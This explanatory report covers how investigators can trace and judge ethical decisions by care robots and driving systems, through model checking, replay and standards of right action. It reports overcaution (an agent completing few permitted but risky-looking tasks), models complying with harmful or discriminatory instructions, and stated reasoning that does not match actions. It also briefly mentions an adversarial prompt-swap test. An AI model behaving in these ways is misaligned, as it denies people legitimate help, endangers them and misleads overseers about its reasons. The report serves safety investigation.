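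The team also checked whether the robot always ends up selecting some task, which is the property that matters most for the circular rule. The property failed at first. The checker quickly found a counterexample because it tested every possible result of the comparisons, including circular ones. The team reasoned that real distances cannot be circular and added an assumption that the comparisons never form a circle. The property then held.

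This assumption was justified for the original rules because an informal proof supported it. Once the designer added the 0.2 m tolerance, the counterexample would have been a correct warning, but the same assumption would have hidden it. Investigators therefore need to list the assumptions behind a verification result and test each one against the code that was actually running.

The check covered three tasks, fewer than the five options in the rescue trials. Three are enough to find this defect if every pair of tasks has a winner, because any larger circle then contains a circle of three. Bremner and colleagues deposited their verification files in a public archive in February 2019, so outsiders can examine the method.

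Model checking cannot show whether the robot's beliefs were true. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tested a version of the 2014 rescuer's logic against every combination of four outcomes for each of four actions. They proved that the robot selects an action it predicts will leave a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The proof would still hold if the predictions were wrong, so it cannot rule out an input fault.

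The model may also represent the world poorly. Dennis and colleagues recreated the two-person experiment on a five-by-five grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step. In the model, one person never fell into the hole, and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. In the real trials, the robot failed to save either person in 14 of 33 runs. The team attributed the difference mainly to the model's cruder environment, and said that the "people" also moved differently. An investigator could reasonably use such a model to find dangerous situations, but should not quote its probabilities as the odds of another accident.

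The model can also differ from the software. Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the rescuer's logic in another programming language, and their version was closer to the paper's description than to the code that had run on the robot. Bremner and colleagues reduced this difference by translating the decision module automatically, although the checker still worked on a model and not on the Python code. Investigators who find a suspicious state in a model should run the frozen software on the same inputs before they report it.

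### "Why did you do that?"

Traces and counterexamples are hard for non-programmers to read. Researchers have built tools that turn a belief-desire-intention trace into an answer to an ordinary question.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends an earlier method that answers "Why did you do X?" with the program's goals, beliefs and preferences. In the example, a software agent picks up its own staff card on the way to making coffee in the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

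- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

People who ask why an agent did something often have a particular alternative in mind. With the new method, the answer to "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" can have just two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card.

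This form of question suits an accident investigation, where an investigator could ask why the care robot carried on with the tea instead of blocking the resident's way. The method works only for alternatives in the program's tree of goals and plans that the program could have started at the same choice point. If blocking the resident's way is not among them, the method cannot answer the question, but the investigator has learned that the designers may never have given the robot that option.

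Some of the method's shortcuts are risky in an investigation. It assumes that every step before the puzzling action was correct, and it omits the reasons for those steps. That is sensible for a user who wants a short answer, but if the robot made its mistake ten seconds earlier, the explanation would leave it out. The method also explains actions that the program took. In the circular example, the program chose nothing, so investigators need to know why no rule fired, which the tool is not designed to explain.

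A summary of the trace such as "The robot preferred carrying the tea to blocking her way" may be accurate, but it only restates how the robot ranked the two actions. Investigators still have to find the rule or threshold that produced that ranking, and then ask the people who wrote it for their reasons.

Winikoff tested explanations on human participants and found some evidence that participants preferred contrastive ones and trusted the system more after reading them. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. After an accident, a clear explanation could also make people trust a faulty robot more than they should.

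In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from academic institutions to read descriptions of scenes in which a kitchen robot behaved unexpectedly, and to rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind an action averaged 4.38, compared with 3.88 for a long list of the robot's beliefs and 1.59 for a statement of its overall goal. A resident's family would probably also want a short, specific account of the key circumstances. Investigators need the long list as well, because the false belief may be one that nobody thought was important.

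Wang and colleagues also designed software that decides when a robot should explain itself. It stores which actions a user would expect to follow each other and triggers an explanation when the robot's next action is unexpected. These explanations could leave a record of the robot's reasons before an accident. But a robot that carries on with the tea is doing what the user expects, so the software would not trigger an explanation. For a failure to act, investigators would have to go back to the log, check each belief against the timeline, and work out which rule should have fired.

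## Tracing a decision made by a learned system

A neural network has no list of rules for an investigator to check. Suppose the care robot runs on one, and its recorder has stored every camera image that went in and every motor command that came out. The network turned images into commands by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. None of these weights is labelled "her safety", and the log has no entry in which the software compares a fall with a late cup of tea. Storing all the intermediate results would only add more unlabelled numbers.

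Investigators cannot tell the reason from the robot's movements either. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which describes a method for training driving models, points out that the same motion can have different causes. A robot that slows down near the cellar may have detected the resident or the edge of a rug. To find out which, investigators have to change the inputs and see whether the output changes.

The evidence on how well this works comes from recorded driving scenes, household simulators and test questions in text, pictures or video. None of it comes from the investigation of a real robot accident.

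### What there is to read

A learned driving planner turns camera images and the car's recent motion into a trajectory, the path for the next few seconds. Uber's software in Tempe logged how it classified the pedestrian. A planner trained as a single network may have no intermediate classification to log, though many recent ones generate a sentence or more of reasoning before the trajectory.

Other robots get their movements from a vision-language-action model, which converts images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a separate reasoning model observes the room, plans the task and directs the action model. The messages between the two models are probably the most useful part of such a robot's log. If the reasoning model sent "keep carrying the tea", investigators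 can look for the fault there. If it sent "stop" and the robot kept walking, they can look at the action model. They need to match messages to movements carefully, because the reasoning model can work on the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

A robot constitution looks more like the written rules of an ethical layer. The developer puts it in the prompt, the text that a language model receives with each request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* tested hundreds of constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about situations described in text and images. The model had to judge whether an instruction violated its constitution, and the alignment score was the share of its answers that agreed with human judgements.

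The best constitution averaged 84.3% across a normal test and a hostile one, in which the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. In the normal test it scored 87.7%. The same model with no constitution scored 83.6%, but it was asked a vaguer question. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so an investigator could not easily tell which parts of it mattered.

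The effect of a rule depends on the model it is given to. On questions drawn from hospital injury reports, Asimov's three laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 90.6% to 92.0% and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.7% to 87.6%. These differences are weak evidence because they amount to only a few questions. The live video demonstrations are easier to interpret. The model accepted an instruction to cut a banana in one demonstration but rejected it in another because its constitution protected fragile items. An investigator could not have predicted the rejection from the constitution alone.

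### Preserving a learned system

Investigators preserve a copy of the software, as they would for any robot, but for a learned system they also need the weights, the exact version of the model and the whole prompt, including any constitution, the manufacturer's hidden instructions and the conversation up to the decision. They also need the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, because many of these models pick partly at random among possible outputs, and identical inputs can lead to different actions.

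The inputs can be hard to preserve. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the description published with the reasoning model, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs. A recorder that stored one image every ten seconds, the default in the draft standard, would lose most of the video the model received. Hansen and Xu add that the model can call Google Search. A search repeated a month later may return different results, so the recorder has to store the original ones.

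If the model runs on the manufacturer's servers, investigators may have to rely on the company to replay the accident. Google DeepMind offers an action model that runs on the robot itself, which should make a copy easier to secure.

### How often the choice recurs

Investigators first replay the accident with the original seed to confirm that their copy of the system makes the same choice the robot made. They then replay it many times with new seeds, because a different choice in a single replay could be due to chance.

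In an invented case, a care robot's log contains the sentence "She is walking to her armchair, so I will continue." The resident had also asked the robot to hurry with the tea. Investigators run 50 replays of the last few seconds before the robot's choice. They then make one change at a time and run 50 more replays for each change, using new random seeds.

| Change to the inputs | Robot carried on with the tea | 95% confidence interval |
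|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17% to 42% |
| Removed the request to hurry | 3 of 50 (6%) | 2% to 16% |
| Removed the armchair from the images | 13 of 50 (26%) | 16% to 40% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts. If investigators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The top row shows that the harmful choice was not a rare outcome and that the robot could generate a safer action, as it did in 36 replays. The 28% applies only to this recorded scene and does not indicate how often such robots fail in other homes.

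Removing the request to hurry lowered the rate by 22 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 36 points. This is good evidence that the request made the harmful choice more likely in this scene, but it does not show that the robot "valued" speed above the resident's safety. The request might have made the model stop checking the hallway, and investigators would need further replays to find out.

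The armchair result counts against the robot's stated reason, but not decisively. The interval for the 2-point difference runs from a 15-point increase to a 19-point reduction, so the armchair could still have had a moderate effect. Replaying each version 500 times would narrow the interval to about 5 or 6 points either side if the rates stayed similar.

Investigators who try 20 changes should expect about one to look important by chance, so they should repeat any striking result with new seeds. If a repaired robot makes the harmful choice in none of 50 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Investigators would need about 300 replays without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

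### Changing one feature of the scene

Deleting an armchair from a video is harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from recorded driving scenes to see how three driving models reacted. They had to erase each object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every frame and camera view in which it appeared. They discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. An investigator who left the armchair's shadow on the carpet could wrongly conclude that the armchair had no effect, because the robot might still be reacting to the shadow.

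When features tend to occur together, investigators have to vary them separately. *AgentBoundary* (2026) did this for software agents (not robots) by creating four versions of each task, which looked either risky or routine and were either permitted or forbidden. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Someone who tested only the forbidden tasks would have missed this low completion rate. A care robot that refuses to help a resident up from the floor could have the same fault if the scene looks dangerous but the robot ought to help.

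Typing a description of the accident into the robot's model and asking what it should do is quick but can mislead, because a correct answer is not evidence that the robot could have recognised the danger through its camera. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on a later version of the ASIMOV benchmark. From a written description, the three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When the models had to recognise risks in video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. The videos were computer-generated, and the models date from September 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

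### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

The sentence about the armchair seems to give the reason for the robot's choice. Investigators can test it by changing the factor it names, as in the table. *Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes a test of this kind. Investigators can also leave the scene unchanged and edit the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual edits, which include inserting a mistake, rewording the text and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the robot makes the same choice after investigators change "armchair" to "cellar stairs", the sentence probably did not determine the choice.

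Manalu and colleagues applied such edits to four driving models, using recorded scenes rather than a moving car. They subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning, then compared what was left with the effect of blanking the cameras. For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the reasoning had on average 3.26% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.65%. These two models evidently needed some text in that position, but its content made little difference. Content mattered more to Alpamayo-1.5, where changing the meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

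The team also checked whether each car's planned path went the way its reasoning stated.

| Model | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on two sets of scenes | 187 of 202 and 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure is a little crude because it is based only on the side where the path ends, and a car that nudged left round a truck could drift back afterwards. But Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of only 1 cm apart, so its stated direction was nearly useless for predicting where it would go.

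AutoVLA's results show why investigators need both tests. Its text usually described the car's path correctly, but changing the text had little effect on the path. An investigator could reasonably use such text to learn what the car was about to do, but it would be poor evidence of why the car chose that path.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. It gave driving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as reasons to brake hard and reasons to accelerate. The models produced nearly identical trajectories as long as they had either camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental". This may improve, since *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes several training methods meant to tie the reasoning to the trajectory. Investigators should therefore test the model involved in the accident instead of relying on results for another one.

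*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which language models used a hint without mentioning it, but also research suggesting that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A robot may not need written reasoning to steer round a truck, but one that works out in writing which of a resident's six medicines clash might depend on its text much more.

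Even faithful reasoning can be incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, so the request to hurry might have influenced the care robot without appearing in its log. The written steps can also be wrong when the decision is right. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that corrected a mistake internally but left it in the text. An error in the log is therefore a reason to run more replays, but it doesn't by itself show that the error caused the accident.

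The same caution applies to explanations drawn from inside the network. An engineer might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a person is near stairs, and report that the robot "knew" about the danger. To show that the pattern affected the choice, investigators would have to suppress or add it during replays and see whether the robot acted differently. Otherwise the pattern may only have accompanied the choice, as AutoVLA's sentences mostly did.

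### Harmful and discriminatory instructions

When a robot causes harm because somebody told it to, investigators want to know whether it was unusual for a robot of that kind to comply. Tests of language models give a rough idea.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave harmful instructions to 72 models in the role of a robotic health attendant. The models violated safety in 54.4% of cases on average, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The average was 13.5% for Claude models, 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama. Most families did relatively badly on instructions to delay an emergency response or tamper with a device. The study tested language models in scenarios, and a real attendant might have other safeguards. Still, the results suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal, so investigators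 should ask how the manufacturer chose its model.

Tests in household simulators have produced similar results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of them. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, simulated robots rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, which tested perception, planning and execution separately, even models that were good at recognising hazards hardly ever refused. Investigators therefore cannot assume, from a log showing that a robot correctly identified a danger, that the danger affected its plan.

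Robots also receive instructions that are physically unsafe without being malicious. Jindal and colleagues showed models pictures of objects, told them the limits of a robot's body (such as the weight it could lift) and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The prompt gave these limits in plain English, so finding a rule in a robot's prompt is weak evidence that the robot followed it.

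Discrimination is harder to see in a single accident, because no single log entry can show it. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested language models on written versions of robot tasks, including rescue and home assistance. The models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". They also accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. The models are now more than two years old, but the method suits an investigation. If a care robot was slow to help a disabled resident, investigators could replay the scene many times, changing only whether she is disabled, and compare how often the robot delays. A clear difference would show that her disability affected the robot's choice.

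Developers have begun to test for some of these problems. Parada introduces the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that their model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. This is the developer's own account, and stopping is the wrong response when the person needs someone to block her way. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Most of the ASIMOV questions about constitutions were yes-or-no questions.

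### Training data and reward as causes

Once investigators have found a preference through replays, they can look for its source in the training. They might search the care robot's training examples for scenes in which a robot carries something past a moving person, and check what that robot did next. If it nearly always carried on, the model may have learned to do the same. They can also read the reward settings. Suppose the care robot gained 10 points for delivering hot tea, lost one point for every second of delay and lost 100 for bumping into someone, but lost no points for a fall that it could have prevented. That omission would be a specification fault, even though nobody wrote a rule about falls.

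Finding a suspicious example or reward doesn't prove that it caused the preference. To test whether it did, the manufacturer could remove the examples or change the reward, retrain the model and repeat the replays. Retraining a large model is expensive, and one retrained model is not enough because two training runs can differ by chance.

Retraining the care robot's model could show that certain data tend to produce the harmful choice, but only replaying the frozen model shows what influenced this robot. Manalu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study, which trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that they could plan well without it. They argue that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model's trajectory depended on its reasoning.

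Training can also explain why a robot's stated reasons are unreliable. The method in *XCoT-VLA* first works out what the car did in a recorded drive. Other AI models then suggest reasons that fit the scene and the manoeuvre, and the method keeps the most consistent one. A driver who braked because she had dropped her phone could be recorded as having braked for a cyclist. A model trained on such data learns to give plausible reasons, but the data may not include the true ones.

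According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models share a design, but Alpamayo-1.5 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. It responded substantially to all three ways of changing the meaning of its reasoning, while Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its actions, but the comparison covers only two models, and neither reliably went the way its text stated.

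### Is replay enough?

Charisi and colleagues argue that a learned system behaves like a black box, because nobody can explain why it learned a particular solution or be sure that it will find one. They think this probably makes it unsuitable for critical systems, whether the learned part makes the ethical choice or only processes sensor data.

This argument is too broad. Charisi and colleagues themselves expect most real-world robots to use learned methods at least for sensing and movement, so it would rule out nearly every care robot, including one with a perfectly readable ethical layer. The argument is also weaker for sensing than for ethical choices. Investigators can measure where the resident was and compare that with the robot's estimate, but they can't measure how much weight the robot should have given her safety.

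Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transport. The company does not say this is because accidents would be hard to investigate. If the care robot ran on one of these models, investigators should ask why its manufacturer thought that was acceptable.

The argument for relying on replay is that a safety investigation is meant to prevent the next accident. If removing the request to hurry nearly eliminates the harmful choice, the manufacturer knows what to work on and can replay the scene after the repair to test it. It doesn't need to know what every weight does. Charisi and colleagues even mention a large set of test cases, judged statistically, as one possible way to specify ethical behaviour.

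That case is convincing for the recorded scene and close variations of it, but much less so for scenes that nobody has replayed. Model checking can cover every combination of inputs to a few written rules, but no comparable check exists for a large network operating in a real house. A repair that works in the hallway could make the robot worse on the stairs. Testing the model alone also leaves out the rest of the robot and its surroundings. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, similarly calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it does not address what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

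Investigators need many more replays when a single failure could kill. To be 95% confident that the robot makes a fatal choice less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 replays without a failure, and the result would apply only to the scene they replayed. For a robot that sometimes interrupts its owner at a bad moment, a few hundred replays would probably be enough.

Charisi and colleagues suggest that a fixed, written policy should handle decisions that could involve someone's death, while the robot learns from its owner how to handle decisions that affect the owner's autonomy. Investigators could then trace the most serious decisions rule by rule and use replay for the rest. They would still need replay for part of a fatal accident, because the written policy would probably depend on a learned system to detect that someone was in danger.

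## Judging whether the decision was wrong

Tracing and replay may show that the care robot detected the resident heading for the cellar, had the option of blocking her way and ranked the tea higher, but they cannot show that this ranking was wrong.

An ethics fault is harder to diagnose than a broken motor, because nobody disputes that the motor should have turned. To find an ethics fault, investigators need a standard of right action, and philosophers have not agreed on one. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) note that the main ethical theories often give different answers to the same dilemma, and that these theories are mainly meant to explain what makes actions right, not to serve as procedures for making decisions.

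Some cases are easy to judge. Charisi and colleagues discuss "considered judgements", common-sense agreements about particular cases, such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot should not let someone fall downstairs to keep her tea hot. But the robot chose between risks without knowing that she would fall, which makes its decision harder to judge.

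### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resident has a 2% chance of a severe injury on the stairs if the robot carries on with the tea (action A). If it steps in front of her (action B), she has a 10% chance of bumping into it and suffering a minor injury. One way to compare the actions is by expected harm, the chance of an injury multiplied by its severity.

| How bad the injuries are | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B | Better action |
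|---|---|---|---|
| Severe 100, minor 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Severe 20, minor 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |

Carrying on was wrong if a severe injury counts 100 and right if it counts 20, even with the same robot, scene and probabilities. The answer changes when a severe injury is five times as bad as a minor one, because the minor injury is five times as likely. Investigators therefore only have to agree on whether the severe injury is more than five times as bad, not on exact numbers. Few people would deny that a broken hip is that much worse than a bruise, but they could reasonably disagree about a broken wrist and a sprained one.

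The calculation leaves out harms other than injury. If getting in the resident's way counts as 2 on the same scale each time, the total for stepping in rises to 2.5, and carrying on is better even when a severe injury counts as 100. The calculation also treats an injury that the robot causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, which many people would dispute.

If stepping in was the better choice, it was still the better choice in the one case in ten where it causes a minor injury, and carrying on was still wrong in the 98 cases in 100 where it leads to no harm. Over 1,000 such cases, robots that always stepped in would cause about 100 minor injuries, while robots that always carried on would allow about 20 severe ones. An investigator who only counted accident reports would find five times as many from the better policy.

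### The robot's own rules and the law

The robot's written rules are the easiest standard to apply. Investigators can use them to check whether the software did what its designers specified, but not whether the specification itself was faulty, so it helps to look at the general principle behind the rule as well. Charisi and colleagues explain that engineers can code an abstract guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. "Keep the resident safe" might become "step in if she will pass within 0.5 m of a hazard", and a choice could follow the coded rule but still violate the original guideline.

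The law has more authority because it binds manufacturers whether or not they agree with it. It can settle whether an action was forbidden, but it leaves many everyday choices open, such as how often a robot may get in someone's way at home. Even on the road, legality is a matter of degree. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a vehicle as travelling "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, so one infraction would not prove that the vehicle failed to meet that standard. An infraction can also be the right choice, as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a child.

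### The German commission's rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules that are more specific than most ethical theories. The transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. The rules are recommendations and not law. Four of them are especially relevant to judging a decision:

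- **Rule 5:** Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising in the first place, for example by making vehicles drive defensively.
- **Rule 7:** If harm is unavoidable, protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
- **Rule 8:** Nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- **Rule 9:** In an unavoidable accident, the software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

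Rule 7 would settle a simple choice between a person and a cup of tea. The commission had doubts about the rule in harder cases, because damage to property could cause an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. It kept the rule because the approach was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

Rule 5 is probably the most useful to investigators. A robot with no good option in the last second before an accident may have had one ten seconds earlier, and that earlier decision is the one to judge.

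Rules 8 and 9 do not settle the hardest cases. The commission observes that a driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts make such judgements afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and engineers cannot easily program them in advance.

The commission saw a case for programming that minimises the number of victims, as long as it reduces everyone's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not reach a consensus on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save.

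The commission also briefly discussed care robots. It accepted robots that lay out a patient's medication but not robots that force the patient to take it, and it wrote that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom. The manufacturer of the care robot could cite the second point if the resident knew that the cellar door was open and meant to go down. Investigators therefore need to find out what she was trying to do.

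### A careful and competent human

Britain's 2024 Act on automated vehicles requires the transport secretary to prepare a *Statement of safety principles*, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes requiring that level and no higher. Its principles are a draft, and the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation.

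This standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. An earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition, so the department describes the standard through behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

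The department mainly wants to use these behaviours to approve vehicles, but it suggests that they could also help to judge a collision afterwards. One draft principle asks a vehicle to minimise the potential for harm when a safety risk occurs. Uber's software in Tempe would have failed this test, because it was designed not to brake hard when braking could only soften the impact. A careful driver who saw a pedestrian in her lane would presumably brake as hard as she could. (The principle did not exist in 2018, and Arizona is not subject to it.)

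A human standard is easy for most people to understand, but it has several weaknesses. One is that it describes safety over many journeys, while investigators have to judge a single decision. The department cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Even a record that good would not show that the software made the right choice in a particular crash.

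Robots also have different abilities from people. If a robot could have prevented an accident that no human could have, judging it by the human standard would excuse it too easily. *Humans, machines, and double standards* notes that the moral choice need not be the same for a person and a vehicle, although several studies suggest that people want both to choose similarly.

The obvious equivalent for the care robot is a careful and competent carer, who would put down the cup. Investigators could ask experienced carers what they would have done with the same information and the same amount of time.

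### Panels of ethicists

Another approach is to ask experts. Dyoub and Lisi describe an ethical Turing test, proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

The test was designed to validate a machine as a whole, so a pass is weak evidence about any one accident. A robot that matched the ethicist in 95 of 100 dilemmas might well pass, but the accident could involve one of the other five. The result also depends on the ethicist, since a consequentialist and someone who believes in strict duties could grade the same robot differently.

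Investigators could adapt the test by asking ten ethicists separately about the accident. They would give each ethicist the information and options the robot had, but not reveal what it chose. If nine would have stepped in, the robot's choice not to is hard to defend. If only five or six would have, informed people disagree about what the robot should have done.

The panel should also give its reasons, because ethicists can reach the same answer for different reasons. Investigators could check whether a panel was consistent by using a rule like the one learned by Anderson and Anderson's system, which Charisi and colleagues describe. The system extracted a general rule from pairs of actions in which one was more ethical than the other. Each action had scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. A rule learned this way would reflect any bias in the choice of cases.

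### What the public prefers

The best-known survey of public opinion is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages. Visitors tended to spare the larger group and younger people. *The Moral Machine experiment*, the 2018 paper that reported the results, argues that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, it would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the vehicles.

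The main criticism of the Moral Machine is that its format produced some of the apparent preferences. Visitors had to choose one group or the other, and could not say that the car should treat them equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* and asked about each characteristic separately. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every characteristic except the number of people. The two surveys differ somewhat, because Bigman and Gray asked about general policy rather than a choice in a particular crash. Still, an investigator could not safely cite the Moral Machine as evidence that people want cars to favour the young.

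The scenarios were also unrealistic because participants knew for certain who everyone was and how likely they were to die, as PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* points out. And people's preferences can conflict. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research in which participants thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its occupants first.

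A deeper objection is that a majority can be wrong. The paper *Machine Ethics* argues that the Moral Machine reflects social customs and cannot show what is right. No instrument can measure what is right the way a sound meter measures loudness, so public opinion still deserves some weight. It is most useful when the people affected are choosing between risks to themselves. Investigators could ask residents who live with care robots how many needless interruptions they would accept to prevent one fall. If most would accept 14 and the robot's threshold implied one, the manufacturer would need to explain the difference.

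### Hindsight bias

Whichever standard investigators choose, they usually apply it knowing that somebody was hurt. That knowledge makes the accident look more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that anyone who caused an accident was careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford students. The students heard about a city that could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge in winter and prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. Hiring the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. One group decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others learned that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city was to blame.

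| What the students knew | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| No flood had happened | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| A flood had happened | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| A flood had happened, and the judge warned about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Both hindsight groups had instructions to use only the information available when the city made its decision. The judge's extra warning made almost no difference. The students answered individually instead of deliberating as a jury would. The setting may also have affected the results, because the foresight group heard a planning meeting and the others heard a trial.

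Knowing the outcome can sway experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to a US health agency's summary of the study, reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the outcome was severe.

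The remedy is to judge the decision by what the robot could have known at the time. Investigators can keep the outcome from the people who judge, which courts find difficult. They can give a panel a file that stops at the moment of the decision, mixed with files from similar scenes that ended harmlessly, so that the panel would not know which scene led to the fall. Investigators who already know the outcome could write down reasons why events might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski report that exercises like this reduced the bias in earlier studies, though no known technique removed it completely. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructions to jurors.

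"Could have known" covers more than the robot's actual beliefs. If the robot estimated the risk of a severe injury at 2%, investigators should ask whether carrying on was reasonable given that estimate, and separately whether its sensors and past data should have led it to a higher one. One fall does not show that the estimate was too low. But if robots of the same model had estimated 2% in 500 similar scenes, and there were 40 severe injuries instead of the expected 10 or so, the estimate was too low, and the manufacturer could have known this if it had collected the reports before the accident.

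### When reasonable standards disagree

Suppose investigators obtain these results for a care robot whose rules forbid it to hurt people but do not mention rescues.

| Standard | Invented result |
|---|---|
| The robot's written rules | Carrying on complied with them |
| The law | No law required the robot to step in |
| Careful and competent carers | All would have stepped in |
| Ten ethicists who did not know the outcome | Nine would have stepped in |
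| Residents with similar robots | 80% wanted the robot to step in |

The report should not simply count how many of these five standards support the robot's decision. Following the written rules does not show that the decision was right when the complaint is that those rules are incomplete, and neither does the absence of a law against it. Investigators could report with high confidence that the robot followed its rules and that the rules were deficient, which makes this a specification fault. They should name the standards behind that judgement so that a reader who rejects one can see whether the others still support it.

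Now suppose the resident knew about the open door, wanted something from the cellar and had told the robot to keep out of her way. The ethicists and the carers each split five to five. A finding that the decision was either "right" or "wrong" would hide this disagreement. The report should explain that it depends on how much weight her wishes deserve against a 2% chance of severe injury. The German commission is a good model because it stated firmly what its members agreed on, admitted where they had no consensus and recommended further study.

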